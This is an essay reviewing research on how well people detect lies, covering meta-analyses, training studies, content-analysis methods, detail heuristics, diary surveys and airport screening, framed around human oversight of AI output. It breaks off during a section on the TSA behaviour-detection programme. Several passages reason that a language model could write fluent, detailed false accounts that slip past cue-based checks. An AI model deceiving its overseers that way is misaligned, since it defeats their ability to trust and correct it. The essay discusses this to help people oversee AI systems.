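# Procedures versus signs of deception in the oversight of AI

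## Laboratory experiments on how well people spot lies

In most experiments on lie detection, researchers record people, usually students, making short statements, half of them true and half false. They then play the recordings to other people, who mark each one as a truth or a lie. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006), still the standard summary of this work, is a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) that covers 206 documents and 24,483 judges. On average the judges were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

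Judges classified 61% of true statements and 47% of false ones correctly. Their hit rate (the share of lies they called lies) was therefore 47%, and their false alarm rate (the share of truths they called lies) was 39%, so an accusation is weak evidence of a lie. When judges saw equal numbers of lies and truths, about 55% of the statements they called lies were lies. Part of the pattern comes from truth bias, the tendency to judge more statements true than false whatever the real mix. Judges called about 56% of all statements true.

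Bond and DePaulo deliberately limited their analysis to simple tasks. They excluded studies that trained the judges or told them where to look, studies in which judge and speaker already knew each other, and studies that gave the judges a polygraph record or a systematic coding of the speaker's behaviour. They also excluded role-played lies, participants under 17, and experiments that used only lies or only truths. In a typical remaining experiment, 41 judges each assessed 16 statements from 16 strangers, and a statement lasted 52 seconds. The 54% figure therefore covers quick judgments of strangers, and doesn't measure how well people detect lies when they have a week, written records and a second witness.

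Within those limits, the results are very consistent. Of the 292 samples that reported percentages, more than three quarters averaged above 50% accuracy and fewer than one in seven averaged above 60%. The best sample reached 73% and the worst 31%, but such extreme scores came from small experiments. The experiment with the most judgements (10,304) averaged 54.3%. Earlier reviews found slightly higher accuracy. A 1980 review found 57% across ten experiments, and a 2000 review found 56.6% across 39.

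### Why 54% is also a medium-sized effect

The same data yield a standardised effect (*d*) of about 0.40, and Bond and DePaulo call this ability "nontrivial". This is consistent with a score only four percentage points above chance, because the two figures express the same gap on different scales.

Judges called 61% of truths and about 52% of lies true, a gap of roughly nine points. The effect size *d* is this gap divided by the standard deviation across judges, which measures how much their scores vary. If the standard deviation is about 22 points, *d* is 0.40. That is larger than about 60% of the effects in a compilation of 474 lines of research in social psychology, which is the basis for calling the effect "nontrivial".

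This comparison is a fair way to judge whether people have any ability to spot lies, and they do have some. But an overseer, meaning a person responsible for deciding whether an AI system's output may be accepted, needs to know how often a single verdict is right. Another index in the same paper, *d′*, is more useful for that. It divides the average difference in apparent honesty between truths and lies by the spread of impressions that individual statements make. It averaged 0.24. A judge with that much discrimination and no bias towards either answer is right 54.8% of the time at best.

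### Silent film, strangers and conversation

Critics have named many conditions under which people ought to do better than this. Bond and DePaulo sorted their samples by several of them, with these raw averages:

| Condition | Judgements correct | Statements judged true |
|---|---|---|
| Video without sound | 50.5% | 52.2% |
| Sound only | 53.0% | 58.8% |
| Video with sound | 54.0% | 56.3% |
| Speaker has no special motive to be believed | 53.4% | 57.2% |
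| Speaker has such a motive | 53.9% | 53.4% |
| Judge has no earlier exposure to the speaker | 53.4% | 56.1% |
| Judge has some earlier exposure | 54.2% | 58.4% |
| Speaker is talking with the judge | 52.3% | 65.3% |
| Speaker is talking with someone else | 54.1% | 55.5% |
| Judge is a layperson | 53.3% | 55.7% |
| Judge is a professional | 54.5% | 52.3% |

Across the table, accuracy varies by four points and belief varies by thirteen, so circumstances change how much people believe far more than how well they tell lies from truths.

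The medium makes the clearest difference to accuracy. Judges who watch a speaker without sound are close to guessing, and showing them only the face or only the body does not help. In experiments that compared media directly, people who read a transcript were more accurate than people who watched silent video, and their accuracy did not differ significantly from that of people who heard the speaker. This matters for AI because most of what an overseer gets from a language model is text, and readers' accuracy is still only about 54%.

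In 20 studies that varied speakers' motivation experimentally, lies were a little easier to tell from truths when speakers badly wanted to be believed (*d* = 0.17). Across the whole literature, this difference disappears, but motivated speakers look less honest whether they are lying or not. In silent video, judges believed 54% of unmotivated speakers and 47% of motivated ones. Bond and DePaulo attribute this to a double standard. People excuse their own lies easily but imagine other liars as tormented by guilt, so an honest person who is afraid of being disbelieved looks like the liar they imagine.

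The judges were also mostly assessing strangers. In 21 direct comparisons, prior exposure to a speaker raised accuracy from 52.3% to 55.9%, which is still poor. The few studies of long-term acquaintances found accuracy within a few percentage points of 50%.

Most judges also had no chance to ask questions. Eleven studies compared people who talked with the speaker to people who only watched, and found no significant difference in accuracy, though those who talked with the speaker were more trusting. But ordinary conversation is a weak test of whether questioning helps, because interview experiments show that questioners who have evidence and use it can do much better.

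### Professionals and "wizards"

Police officers, judges, psychiatrists and auditors meet liars at work, but in experiments such professionals spot lies about as accurately as laypeople. In 19 studies where both groups judged the same statements, the difference was close to zero (*d* = −0.03, if anything in the laypeople's favour). Across all samples, Bond and DePaulo found that professionals were right 54.5% of the time and laypeople 53.3%. After they adjusted for other differences between the studies, the figures were 53.8% and 53.3%. Aamodt and Custer's review of the same year found similar accuracy, about 55.5% for professionals and 54.2% for laypeople. Professionals are, however, less likely to believe people.

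In 2008 the same two meta-analysts pooled 247 samples and found that judges hardly differed in ability, after allowing for the luck that affects scores on any short test. Judges differed more in how readily they believed people than in how well they told lies from truths. The top scorers did no better than chance variation would predict, so the results gave no sign of a few gifted individuals hidden by the average.

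The psychologists Maureen O'Sullivan and Paul Ekman screened thousands of people and reported a few dozen "wizards" who scored very high on more than one test. Some people could score this well by luck. Suppose that everyone has the same true accuracy of 54% and takes a test of 16 statements. About one person in 43 will get 13 or more right by chance. Of 10,000 people, some 230 would pass, and five or six of them would also pass a second, similar test. Bond and a colleague argued in 2007 that chance could explain the wizards' scores, though they did not rule out that wizards exist. Settling the question would require testing the supposed wizards on many new statements to see whether their scores hold. Until that is done, an organisation has no sound way to staff an oversight team with them.

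### Wrong cues or weak cues

One explanation for why people do so badly is that they look for the wrong cues, which are features of how something is said or done that people take as signs of lying. In 51 of the 58 countries that one worldwide survey covered, the cue people named most often concerned the liar's gaze, but averted eyes do not indicate lying. The rival explanation is that liars and truth-tellers behave nearly alike, so judges have almost nothing to find. Instruction might correct wrong beliefs about cues, but it would help little if the rival explanation is right.

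Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, set the two explanations against each other. They used the lens model, a scheme that the psychologist Egon Brunswik devised for judgements that people make from uncertain signs. It breaks accuracy into three parts. One first uses a set of cues to predict, by regression, whether each speaker is lying, and notes how well the prediction correlates with the facts. Next one uses the same cues to predict whether judges will *call* each speaker a liar, and notes how well that works. Finally one correlates the two sets of predictions, which shows whether judges lean on the cues that matter. If the errors of the two regressions are unrelated, accuracy is the product of the three:

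accuracy = (how well cues predict lying) × (how well cues predict verdicts) × (match between the two)

0.21 = 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93

By these figures, judges already use nearly the right cues. Using exactly the right ones would raise their accuracy only from 0.21 to about 0.23. If they also applied the cues with perfect consistency, they would reach 0.36, the most these cues allow. In other fields where researchers have applied the model, cues predict the facts with an average correlation of 0.80, and human accuracy is correspondingly higher, at 0.56.

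The 0.93 is the least certain number in the equation. Hartwig and Bond could not measure it within single studies, so they divided 0.21 by the other two figures, which come from different sets of experiments. Any error in those figures therefore affects the 0.93. They also had to assume that the regression errors are unrelated. When they instead assumed the small correlations typical of other fields, the match fell to between 0.73 and 0.86. Even then, the weakness of the cues limits accuracy more than the other factors do.

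Hartwig and Bond compared how strongly each of 57 cues is related to lying and to being judged a liar. The two measures correlated at 0.59 across cues, and at 0.72 in studies that measured both on the same speakers. Where they differed significantly, judges had overrated the cue, and judges never read a valid cue in the wrong direction. On average, a cue was almost three times as strongly related to judges' verdicts (0.25) as to lying (0.09).

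The signs people claim to look for turned out to be a poor guide to what sways them. Eye contact was only weakly related to their verdicts (−0.15). They distrusted speakers who seemed incompetent (0.59) or ambivalent (0.49), and accounts that seemed implausible (0.47) or short on detail (0.37). This is a concern for anyone who reads AI output, because a fluent model can produce competent, decisive, plausible and detailed text whether or not the content is true.

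The weak-cue explanation also accounts for why training people to read signs of lying improves their accuracy only slightly. If judges already use roughly the right cues, teaching them the right cues will help little.

### Do high stakes make lies easier to see?

Practitioners' most common complaint is that students have nothing at stake when they lie. They argue that a suspect who faces prison feels fear and guilt, which leak into the face and voice. Hartwig and Bond (2014), in *Lie Detection from Multiple Cues*, tested this "leakage hypothesis" without relying on human judges. They collected 144 samples, with more than 9,000 speakers in total, in which researchers had statistically combined two or more cues to predict who was lying.

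The stakes made no significant difference to how well cues predicted lying. The correlation was 0.55 in the 16 samples where speakers were highly motivated, 0.48 where they were moderately motivated and 0.54 where they had no special motive. Most of the highly motivated liars were covering up a crime. Strong emotion did not matter either (0.55 with it, 0.51 without). The same analysis addresses the complaint about student volunteers: their lies were about as detectable as other people's (0.50 against 0.55). Sixteen samples are too few to rule out a modest effect of high stakes, but they don't support the large effect that critics expect. A likely reason for the lack of a large effect is that high stakes frighten innocent suspects as well as guilty ones.

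The same paper also gives some support to the use of cues. Equations that combined the cues in each study had a pooled correlation with deception of 0.52, compared with an average of 0.43 for the best single cue. The 0.52 is inflated, because each team built its equation from the same statements it was predicting. Hartwig and Bond estimated that the correlation would drop to 0.42 on new statements, which corresponds to about 68% correct. That is well above the 54% that people achieve, and it suggests that the cues together contain more information than people extract from them. But building such an equation requires many similar statements already known to be true or false, which a judge facing one speaker does not have.

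The 68% deserves more doubt than the finding on stakes because it comes from a correction formula, and at least one prominent equation has since failed when its author tried it on new cases. In 2012 the psychologist Leanne ten Brinke and her colleagues studied high-stakes lies in televised appeals for the return of missing relatives, some made by people who had killed the relative. A raised eyebrow, a smile, fewer words and tentative phrases such as "I guess" together separated the honest from the deceptive with 90% accuracy. UBC Magazine's *Why spotting a liar can be harder than you think* reports that when ten Brinke later applied the same cues to new appeals, some appeared again and others did not, and overall they did no better than chance.

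### Cue effects that shrink

That failure fits a wider pattern in research on cues to deception. Luke (2019), in *Lessons From Pinocchio*, examined the published research and simulated how such a literature would look under various conditions. A small study can reach statistical significance only if the difference it observes is large. If journals then print mainly significant results, the published effects are overestimates, which shrink as larger samples come in. Luke concludes that many of the published effects may be greatly inflated. Drawing on the same analysis, *Research on Non-verbal Signs of Lies and Deceit*, a 2020 review, adds that raters had wide freedom in how they coded behaviour and that researchers under-reported null results. The review itself concludes that watching people's behaviour does not reveal deceit.

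Estimates of accuracy had already shrunk in a similar way. For experiments in which judges rate honesty on a scale instead of answering yes or no, three early reviews had put the judges' ability to tell lies from truths at between 0.86 and 1.14 standard deviations, which would be strong. One of those reviews covered 16 studies and another covered seven. Bond and DePaulo, using 107 samples, found 0.35 standard deviations.

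If cues are weaker than the literature makes them look, the lens model's ceiling of 0.36 is too high, which strengthens the case that cues are weak. The effect on the case that people choose their cues well is less clear. Pure noise would tend to hide any resemblance between the cues people use and the cues that work, so the correlation of 0.59 suggests some real resemblance. But if researchers found it easier to publish the cues that everybody expected, part of the resemblance is an artefact.

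Some researchers still defend the use of cues. In *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*, Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023) argue that people struggle to combine many weak cues and would do better to use only one. In their experiments, judges who were free to use any cue performed at chance, while those who attended only to how detailed a statement was could tell lies from truths. Detail is a sensible cue to choose. The communication researcher Timothy Levine, who is otherwise scathing about this literature, names the number of details as probably its best-documented finding. In the older meta-analytic data, its correlation with lying is about −0.20. But the heuristic fails when the speaker knows about it, because details are easy to invent, especially for a language model.

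### Claims of unconscious detection

Experiments in which people must say outright whether someone is lying may underestimate how well people detect deceit. Ten Brinke, Vohs and Carney (2016) point out that evolution should have favoured this ability wherever deceit exists, yet people in such experiments are right 54% of the time. They propose that some of the ability operates below awareness. Indirect measures, such as how quickly a person associates a speaker's face with words about dishonesty, might then pick up what explicit verdicts miss.

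There is some evidence for a trace of this kind. In 2014, ten Brinke and two colleagues reported an experiment in which indirect measures outperformed explicit judgements. Hartwig and Bond cite older findings that judges feel more confident after watching a truth than after watching a lie, whichever verdict they give. They also cite a study of people in close relationships, in which judges' explicit verdicts were inaccurate but they reported more suspicion after lies than after truths.

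None of this has produced a usable detector. Hartwig and Bond doubt that relying on intuition would improve accuracy by much, because intuition draws on the same weak cues. Ten Brinke's group similarly limits its prediction to whatever cues are available. A difference that shows up reliably in the average of many reactions may still be useless for deciding whether one speaker is lying. In the main meta-analysis, for example, the effect was 0.40 but accuracy was 54%.

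### Truth-default theory and the mix of lies and truths

According to Levine's truth-default theory, which he set out in 2014 and at greater length in the book *Duped* (2019), people normally presume that a statement is honest. They consider whether it might be a lie only when something prompts them to, such as an obvious motive, a contradiction or a warning from a third person. Since most communication is honest, this presumption usually serves people well, but it leaves them vulnerable when someone does lie.

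One consequence is the veracity effect: people are more accurate on truths than on lies, because they lean towards belief. It follows that the overall score depends on what they happen to be judging. In the probability model that Levine developed with Hee Sun Park, the relation is a weighted average:

accuracy = (accuracy on truths × share of truths) + (accuracy on lies × share of lies)

A judge who correctly identifies 61% of truths and 47% of lies scores 61% when every statement is true, about 60% when one in ten is a lie, 54% when half are lies, and 47% when all are lies. The score changes even though the judge's skill stays the same. In an experiment that Levine and three colleagues published in 2006, accuracy followed this straight line as the proportion of lies changed.

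The 54% accuracy figure is thus partly a product of showing judges equal numbers of lies and truths. Of the 384 samples in Bond and DePaulo's 2006 meta-analysis, 343 used an even split. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reexamines those data using truth-default theory and discusses truth bias, the veracity effect and the implications of the near-universal 50–50 design. Bond and DePaulo had already calculated that accuracy would be roughly 60% where almost nobody lies and 48% where almost everybody does. They also warned that liars who can choose their setting will choose the one where people are most trusting, which the simple formula doesn't take into account.

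The 50–50 design also probably makes people look better at catching lies than they are. Judges in a laboratory have to decide about every statement, whereas people in daily life accept much of what they hear without reflection, as Bond and DePaulo note. The 56% of statements that judges call true may therefore understate how trusting people usually are. It may also understate how trusting an overseer would be when approving a series of routine outputs with no particular reason to stop at any of them.

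Street argues that truth bias comes from people adapting to the information they have, not from gullibility. On his account, when a statement offers no good clue, people rely on what they know about the situation, and since most people tell the truth most of the time, "true" is the sensible guess. The two accounts differ on whether belief is the default or the result of a reasonable inference. Both are consistent with people believing less when they have reason to expect lies.

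Being more suspicious does not necessarily make people more accurate overall, however. Across the samples in the 2006 meta-analysis, those with higher accuracy on lies tended to have lower accuracy on truths (a correlation of −0.53), which Bond and DePaulo attributed mainly to differences in how suspicious the judges were. Kim and Levine likewise found in 2011 that suspicion raised accuracy on lies and lowered it on truths, by amounts that roughly cancelled out.

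## Experiments that train people to read signs of lying

Researchers have tested how much it helps to teach people which cues to look for. In the usual experiment, they split volunteers, nearly always students, into two groups. Only one group gets a lesson, typically about half an hour long, on signs of lying such as speech errors and fidgeting, or on features of the story itself. Both groups then take the usual judgement test, with about 20 statements, and the difference between their scores is the effect of the training.

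Three meta-analyses have pooled such experiments. Frank and Feeley published the first in 2003 and Driskell the second in 2012. The largest is by Hauch, Sporer and colleagues (2016), in *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?*

| Meta-analysis | Studies | Comparisons of trained and untrained groups | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank and Feeley (2003) | 11, all published | 20 | *r* = 0.20 (*d* = 0.41) |
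| Driskell (2012) | 16, all published, with 2,847 trainees | 30 | *d* = 0.50 |
| Hauch and colleagues | 30, of which 8 unpublished | 55 | *g* = 0.33 |

Here *d* is the gap between trained and untrained groups in standard deviations, and *g* is the same measure corrected for small samples. All three reviews found that training helps somewhat. The latest estimate is the lowest and probably the best, mainly because it includes studies the others missed. Hauch and colleagues found 13 experiments that Driskell had left out, with an average effect of only 0.08. They also criticised both earlier reviews for comparing several trained groups with the same control group as if each comparison were independent. That seems to have mattered less, since Driskell got 0.54 after counting each study only once.

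Publication bias may still inflate the newer figure a little, since the published studies averaged 0.37 and the unpublished ones 0.20. Results ranged from −0.67 to 1.42, and in ten of the 30 studies the trained group did worse than the untrained one. Experiments on the Reid technique, an interrogation method popular with American police, produced results near both ends of this range. Students who learned its cues became worse at judging interviews about a mock crime (−0.67). In another experiment, a group trained in the technique did much better than controls at judging interviews from real theft cases (1.26).

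### The gain in percentage points

To turn *g* into percentage points, one multiplies it by the spread of judges' scores. The following estimate is rough, because it assumes that the spread comes only from luck. A judge who is right 54% of the time and marks 20 statements will have a standard deviation of

√(0.54 × 0.46 ÷ 20) ≈ 0.11, or 11 percentage points.

With a spread of 11 points, the overall gain is 0.33 × 11, or about 4 points, which raises accuracy from 54% to roughly 58%. Each judge marks only about ten lies and ten truths, so the spread for each kind is wider, at about 16 points. The gain is then about 7 points on lies (*g* = 0.42) and about 1 point on truths (*g* = 0.06). Real judges also differ in skill and suspicion, which widens the spread, so the true gains could be somewhat larger.

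The estimate agrees with Levine (2018), who reports in *Scientific Evidence and Cue Theories in Deception Research* that training improves accuracy by four or five percentage points. He notes that this is the difference between judging 11 out of 20 statements correctly and judging 12 correctly.

### More skill or more suspicion?

People who simply become more suspicious identify more lies correctly but fewer truths. Because training improves accuracy on lies and hardly changes accuracy on truths, Levine argues that it mainly makes people more cynical, rather than better at telling lies from truths.

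In the figures he cites, judges correctly identified 49% of lies and 58% of truths without training, and 55% of lies and 56% of truths with it. Training therefore raised the share of lies they caught by six points and the share of truths they mistook for lies by two, from 42% to 44%. If the judges had only become more willing to say "lie", both shares would have risen by roughly four points, the average of the two increases. So about four of the six points gained on lies come from greater suspicion, and about two from better discrimination. With equal numbers of lies and truths, the chance that an accusation is correct rises from 54% to 56%.

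The larger meta-analysis found better results from training. By the rough conversion above, training raised the share of lies that judges caught by about seven percentage points and lowered the rate of false accusations by about one. The same arithmetic attributes three points of the gain in lies caught to greater suspicion and four to better discrimination. But only 11 of the 30 studies reported lies and truths separately, so both breakdowns are imprecise.

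The effect of training also depends on which signs people are taught to look for. Among those 11 studies, programmes that taught signs of lying improved accuracy on lies (0.55) but barely changed accuracy on truths (−0.05). Programmes that taught signs of truthfulness greatly improved accuracy on truths (0.78) and had a smaller effect on lies (0.25). The training may have changed people's tendency to judge statements true or false more than their skill at telling them apart. In 2009 Masip and three colleagues taught people worthless cues, describing them to some as signs of lying and to others as signs of truth. Each group's judgements shifted strongly towards what it had been taught to look for.

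### Placebo training

Trained judges might also do better because any lesson makes them pay closer attention. Comparing them with an untrained group can't rule this out, so Levine and four colleagues added a third group in experiments published in 2005, similar to the placebo group in a drug trial.

In the first experiment, one group learned four cues that earlier research had linked to lying, a second learned four cues it had found useless, and a third learned nothing. The group with the useless cues did best and the group with the "valid" cues did worst. When the researchers later coded the recordings to find out why, they found that three of the four valid cues differed between lies and truths in the opposite direction from what the literature predicted. The recordings came from only two speakers, and Levine reports that these two differed from each other far more than either differed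 between lying and telling the truth.

The advantage of the useless cues disappeared when the team repeated the experiment. In the final experiment, the team taught cues that it already knew would work on the test recordings. Accuracy was 50% without training, 56% with placebo training and 58% with valid training, so placebo training alone produced three quarters of the gain. Both kinds of training also made people call many more statements lies (*d* = 0.81). The remaining two percentage points required the trainers to know in advance how these particular liars would behave, which nobody knows about a new liar.

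The 56% is limited evidence, however. When Hauch and colleagues pooled five studies of bogus training or bogus feedback, the average effect was 0.15 and not statistically significant. Without Levine's final experiment, it fell to 0.03. A placebo effect can evidently be large in a single experiment, but it does not reliably explain the whole benefit of training.

Micro-expressions are very brief facial expressions that are supposed to reveal an emotion the speaker wants to hide. They make a good test case because people can learn to see them. In 2019 Jordan and colleagues compared the Micro-Expressions Training Tool, which teaches people to recognise them, with bogus training and no training. People trained with the tool were no better at telling lies from truths than either of the other groups, and no better than chance. Other researchers have found that training people to recognise emotions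 more generally also did not change how well they judged honesty.

Training can fail even when people learn the material. In an experiment with about 150 older adults, those who studied facial cues became better at recognising the cues but worse at detecting lies, while an untrained group improved on the second test. Learning to recognise a sign doesn't help people detect lies if liars don't show it more often than honest people do.

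### Better training and better cues

Defenders of training reply that most of these experiments test it poorly. Docan-Morgan complains that researchers teach thin content, leave both trainer and trainee passive, and don't find out what trainees need. Frank and Feeley thought that existing experiments might underestimate how much training can help police officers, because too little was at stake in the lies they used.

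The evidence partly supports the first complaint. Lessons of up to 20 minutes had no effect on average (−0.03), while those of more than an hour had an effect of 0.49, though only three studies tested lessons that long. Written instructions helped trainees, but a lecture or video alone did not. The evidence on stakes is weaker. Training effects were somewhat larger in the four studies with highly motivated speakers (0.51, against 0.35 with no special motive), but the difference was not significant.

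Matsumoto et al. (2012) came closer to what the defenders ask for by teaching law enforcement officers a mixture of verbal and nonverbal signs. The officers improved at judging both lies and truths about a mock crime, but not statements of opinion. Humintell, a company that sells such training, hosts the paper on its website.

Teaching people to attend to what a speaker says has produced more promising results. In the review by Hauch and colleagues, training in verbal content had an average effect of 0.65, or about seven percentage points on the rough conversion above. Training in nonverbal and vocal cues had an average effect of 0.28, and simply telling judges after each verdict whether they were right had one of 0.19. Only seven studies tested verbal training, and five of those taught signs of truthfulness, so part of the gain may be a shift towards believing people. It is still the best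 result in this literature, and it fits the finding that nonverbal cues are especially weak.

Most training in verbal signs of lying draws on two methods of content analysis. In criteria-based content analysis, which German courts accept as evidence, trained raters search a transcript for 19 features, such as a wealth of detail, reported conversation, spontaneous corrections and admitted gaps in memory. The method is based on the idea that someone who lived through an event can recall it, while a liar has to invent it and keep the story consistent. Reality monitoring is based on a similar idea. Raters look for sights, sounds, places, times and feelings, because memories of real events should contain more of them.

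Oberlader, Naefgen and colleagues (2016), in *Validity of Content-Based Techniques to Distinguish True and Fabricated Statements*, pooled 56 studies of the two methods and found an effect of *g* = 1.03. If the scores of true and false statements follow bell curves of equal width, the best cut-off for an effect of that size classifies about 70% of statements correctly. The 1.03 measures how far apart true and false statements score when raters apply the criteria, so it is not a training effect like the 0.65 above, which measures how far trained judges outperform untrained ones.

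The 70% figure also depends on a good cut-off score, and criteria-based content analysis has no standard one. Its users must weigh the score against the speaker's age and abilities and the complexity of the event. A low score does not show that a statement is false, because an honest person can score low when the event was simple and there is little to describe. In some studies, the speaker's familiarity with the kind of event affected scores more than whether the event had happened. Results also varied widely between studies, and about 92% of that variation reflected real differences between them rather than chance (*I*²), so the average is a poor guide to how well the methods would work in a new setting.

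### Judging by detail alone

According to Verschuere and colleagues, one system with 52 cues requires three weeks of training. Their alternative, which is to judge by detail alone, takes only a few sentences to explain.

Most of the lies in the nine studies came from mock crimes. In one set-up, some students stole an exam and then wrote a false account of an innocent 15 minutes on campus, while others truthfully described their time there. Online volunteers then rated the accounts. When the researchers averaged the ratings of each account and applied a cut-off taken from a separate study, ratings of detail classified 65% to 67% of accounts correctly, while ratings of honesty classified only 50% to 52% correctly. These figures are based on the averaged ratings of many people, so a single reader would probably do worse.

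Four interviewers did better still in a live test. They questioned 44 people, scored each answer for detail from 0 to 10, and believed anyone who scored six or more. They were right about 91% of the honest people and 67% of the liars, or 79% overall. The 79% is imprecise because there were so few interviews, but it is far above the usual accuracy of 54%.

In their last two studies, Verschuere and colleagues compared people who judged by detail alone with people who judged by detail and three other cues. Those using detail alone were right 58.9% and 66.4% of the time, and those using four cues 54.3% and 59.1%. Zickfeld and Elbæk (2025), in *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"*, repeated both comparisons with 549 new participants. When people had an explicit cut-off, detail alone was still more accurate, at 67% to 64.2%, but the gap was less than half the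 original. Without the cut-off, detail alone was slightly less accurate (62.4%) than the four cues. So the benefit of using only one cue looks small or absent. But every group in the replication scored above 60%, including the one with four cues, which suggests that directing people to the content of a statement matters more than restricting them to one feature of it.

A team that included Verschuere tested the detail rule again in *Does (Biasing) Nonverbal Information Deteriorate the Accuracy of the Take-the-Best Heuristic* (Lob, Chakir and colleagues, 2024). In the first experiment, judges who used the rule were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 52.6% for unguided judges. In the second, the team chose videos in which honest speakers looked away and liars held the interviewer's gaze. The rule's advantage nearly disappeared on these videos (59.5% against 56.8%), but was very large on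 videos without misleading gaze (83.5% against 57.1%).

Lob and colleagues took this as a sign that people cannot fully ignore a misleading cue even when told to. That may be right, but the two sets of videos also differed in how well detail distinguished honest speakers from liars. The original interviewers had rated the honest speakers four points higher for detail than the liars in the ordinary set, but only two points higher in the misleading one. Each set contained just eight videos, so some of the drop may come from the choice of speakers.

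All these speakers were people, and most were told to lie about something they had supposedly just done. Verschuere and colleagues expect that liars with more at stake might add detail to be believed. Adding detail is difficult and risky for a human liar, because each invented detail takes effort, has to fit the others and gives an investigator something to check.

None of these experiments had a language model as the speaker, so applying their results to AI is an inference. A language model can invent detail very easily, so detail should mostly stop distinguishing its false accounts from its true ones. Suppose its false accounts were exactly as detailed as its true ones, and an overseer used the interviewers' rule of believing any account that scores six or more. The rule would still accept 91% of true accounts, but also 91% of false ones. It would catch only 9% of false accounts, down from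 67%, and its accuracy on an even mix of true and false accounts would be 50%.

The longer lists of criteria would probably be less reliable too, since a model can also write spontaneous corrections and admit to gaps in its memory. Checkable details are a partial exception. A model can produce a receipt number or a file path as easily as any other detail, so an overseer learns little from noticing one. But an overseer who looks up the receipt or opens the file tests the claim against something outside the account, so the result doesn't depend on how convincingly the model wrote it.

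## Field studies and interview experiments on how lies are found out

People also discover most of the lies they catch in daily life by checking claims against outside evidence. In 2002 Hee Sun Park, Timothy Levine and three colleagues asked college students to recall a lie they had detected and describe how they found out. Only 2.4% had relied solely on how the liar spoke or behaved at the time, or 11.3% including those who combined behaviour with some other source. About 62% named other information: somebody told them, they came across physical evidence, the liar confessed, or the story contradicted something they already knew. Most of the liars were friends, partners or relatives, and the students usually learned the truth hours, weeks or months later.

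Later surveys mostly agree. Masip Pallejá and Sánchez Hernández (2019) pooled four of them and found that 82% of the indicators people mentioned came from outside the liar's behaviour and 17% from the behaviour. Levine and Daiku (2019) found the same pattern among customs agents, and Masip and Herrero (2015) found it among police officers and other adults. Masip and Herrero had first asked their respondents how lies can be detected, and most of the answers concerned behaviour, so catching real liars through evidence had apparently not changed the respondents' beliefs about how to do it.

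All these surveys rely on memory, and people may recall the dramatic discoveries and forget the rest. Sánchez, Masip and Herrero (2021), in *How people [try to] detect lies in everyday life*, reduced this problem with a diary. For ten weeks, 25 Spanish students filled in an online form whenever they thought they had detected a lie. They reported 67 lies, 41 of which came to light before the student suspected anything. The table compares those 41 discoveries with a 2018 repeat of the original survey, in which 75 American students each described one lie they had discovered.

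| How the lie came out | 2018 survey (share of students) | Diary study (share of indicators) |
|---|---|---|
| Physical evidence | 37% | 38% |
| Information from a third person | 36% | 16% |
| Confession | 15% | 9% |
| Conflict with what the person already knew | 7% | 19% |
| The liar's speech or behaviour at the time | 1% | 17% |
| Other, or several of these | 4% | 2% |

When the diary-keepers did become suspicious, they often watched the suspected liar for signs of deception. Of the 44 strategies they tried, 14 relied on behaviour and 23 on outside information. But of the 19 they named as most useful, 14 relied on outside information and only four on behaviour.

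These studies describe only the lies that came out. The participants detected about one lie every four weeks, counting four students who signed up but found none. Other research found that people tell an average of one or two lies a day, though a few prolific liars account for many of them, so the students probably missed most of the lies they heard. A lie that leaves no witness and no trace rarely enters such data, so the 82% can't be used to estimate what share of all lies evidence would catch. No one verified that the reported lies were lies, although the students were very sure of them (4.5 on average on a five-point scale).

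The wording of the question also affects the answers, because asking how people "discovered" a lie suggests they had proof, which favours answers about evidence. To test this, the 2018 researchers asked other students about a lie they had *suspected*, and the share who named behaviour rose from 1% to 43%. The researchers think behaviour makes people suspicious and evidence later confirms the lie. That is plausible, but Masip Pallejá and Sánchez Hernández re-examined the data and concluded that outside information also plays a major part in raising suspicion. And since the surveys collect no cases of honest people who looked shifty, they can't show whether behaviour is a good reason for suspicion or only a common one.

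One study contradicts the main pattern. Sánchez and Masip (2020), in *Do people detect deception the way they think they do?*, questioned 70 students, and even those describing a single past lie mentioned more behavioural cues (3.1 on average) than pieces of outside information (1.8). Counting cues may exaggerate the difference, because a nervous liar can blush, stammer and fidget during the same lie, while a single photograph is enough to expose it. The gap was small when counting students instead, with 81% mentioning at least one behavioural cue and 73% at least one piece of outside information.

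### Background knowledge and accuracy

Surveys of detected lies cannot measure how accurately people distinguish lies from truths, because they include no truths, but experiments that give judges some background knowledge can. As Sánchez and colleagues recount, J. P. Blair and two colleagues published eight such experiments in 2010. Judges who saw only the speaker's behaviour were right 57% of the time, and those who also had relevant facts about the situation were right 75% of the time.

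In 2013 Charles Bond and three colleagues told some judges what each speaker stood to gain by lying or by telling the truth. Judges who only watched the speakers were right 51% of the time. Those who watched and also knew the incentives were right 76% of the time, and those who knew the incentives but saw nothing were right 97% of the time. Judges could reach 97% only because the incentives in this experiment almost settled who would lie, which real motives seldom do. The drop from 97% to 76% is worrying because it means people gave weight to behaviour even when they had much better information. An overseer who reads a model's fluent explanation alongside a log of what the model did may make the same mistake.

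### Testing accounts at airports

The closest direct comparison between looking for signs of deception and testing what people say comes from airports. In *Finding a needle in a haystack*, Ormerod and Dando (2015) ran a double-blind randomised trial at international airports, in which a small number of mock passengers with false stories went through security among ordinary travellers. Some agents looked for suspicious behaviour, as existing screening systems required. Others tested each passenger's account by getting the passenger to talk and then asking about things a person with that story should know. Agents who tested accounts caught 66% of the deceptive passengers, compared with fewer than 5% for agents who looked for signs.

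Agents watching a long queue catch fewer than 5% of liars, far below the 47% of lies that judges catch in the laboratory. This is probably because laboratory judges must give a verdict on every statement, while the agents let nearly everyone through.

The gap is large enough to be hard to dismiss, but both figures are hit rates, which measure only the share of liars caught. Agents who suspected almost everybody would catch most liars too, so the method's value also depends on how many honest passengers the agents stopped. Ormerod and Dando devised the method they tested, so their result would be more secure if an independent team replicated it.

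### The American behaviour detection programme

The United States tried the sign-based approach on a large scale. Its Transportation Security Administration (TSA) began testing a programme called Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques in 2003, and by 2012 had about 3,000 behaviour detection officers at 176 airports. Officers worked in pairs, watching the queue and giving passengers points for any of 94 listed signs of stress, fear or deception. They typically had less than 30 seconds for each person. Anyone who scored above a threshold faced a search and a casual conversation, which took 13 minutes on average. If the score rose further, or the officers found something such as a forged document, they called the police.

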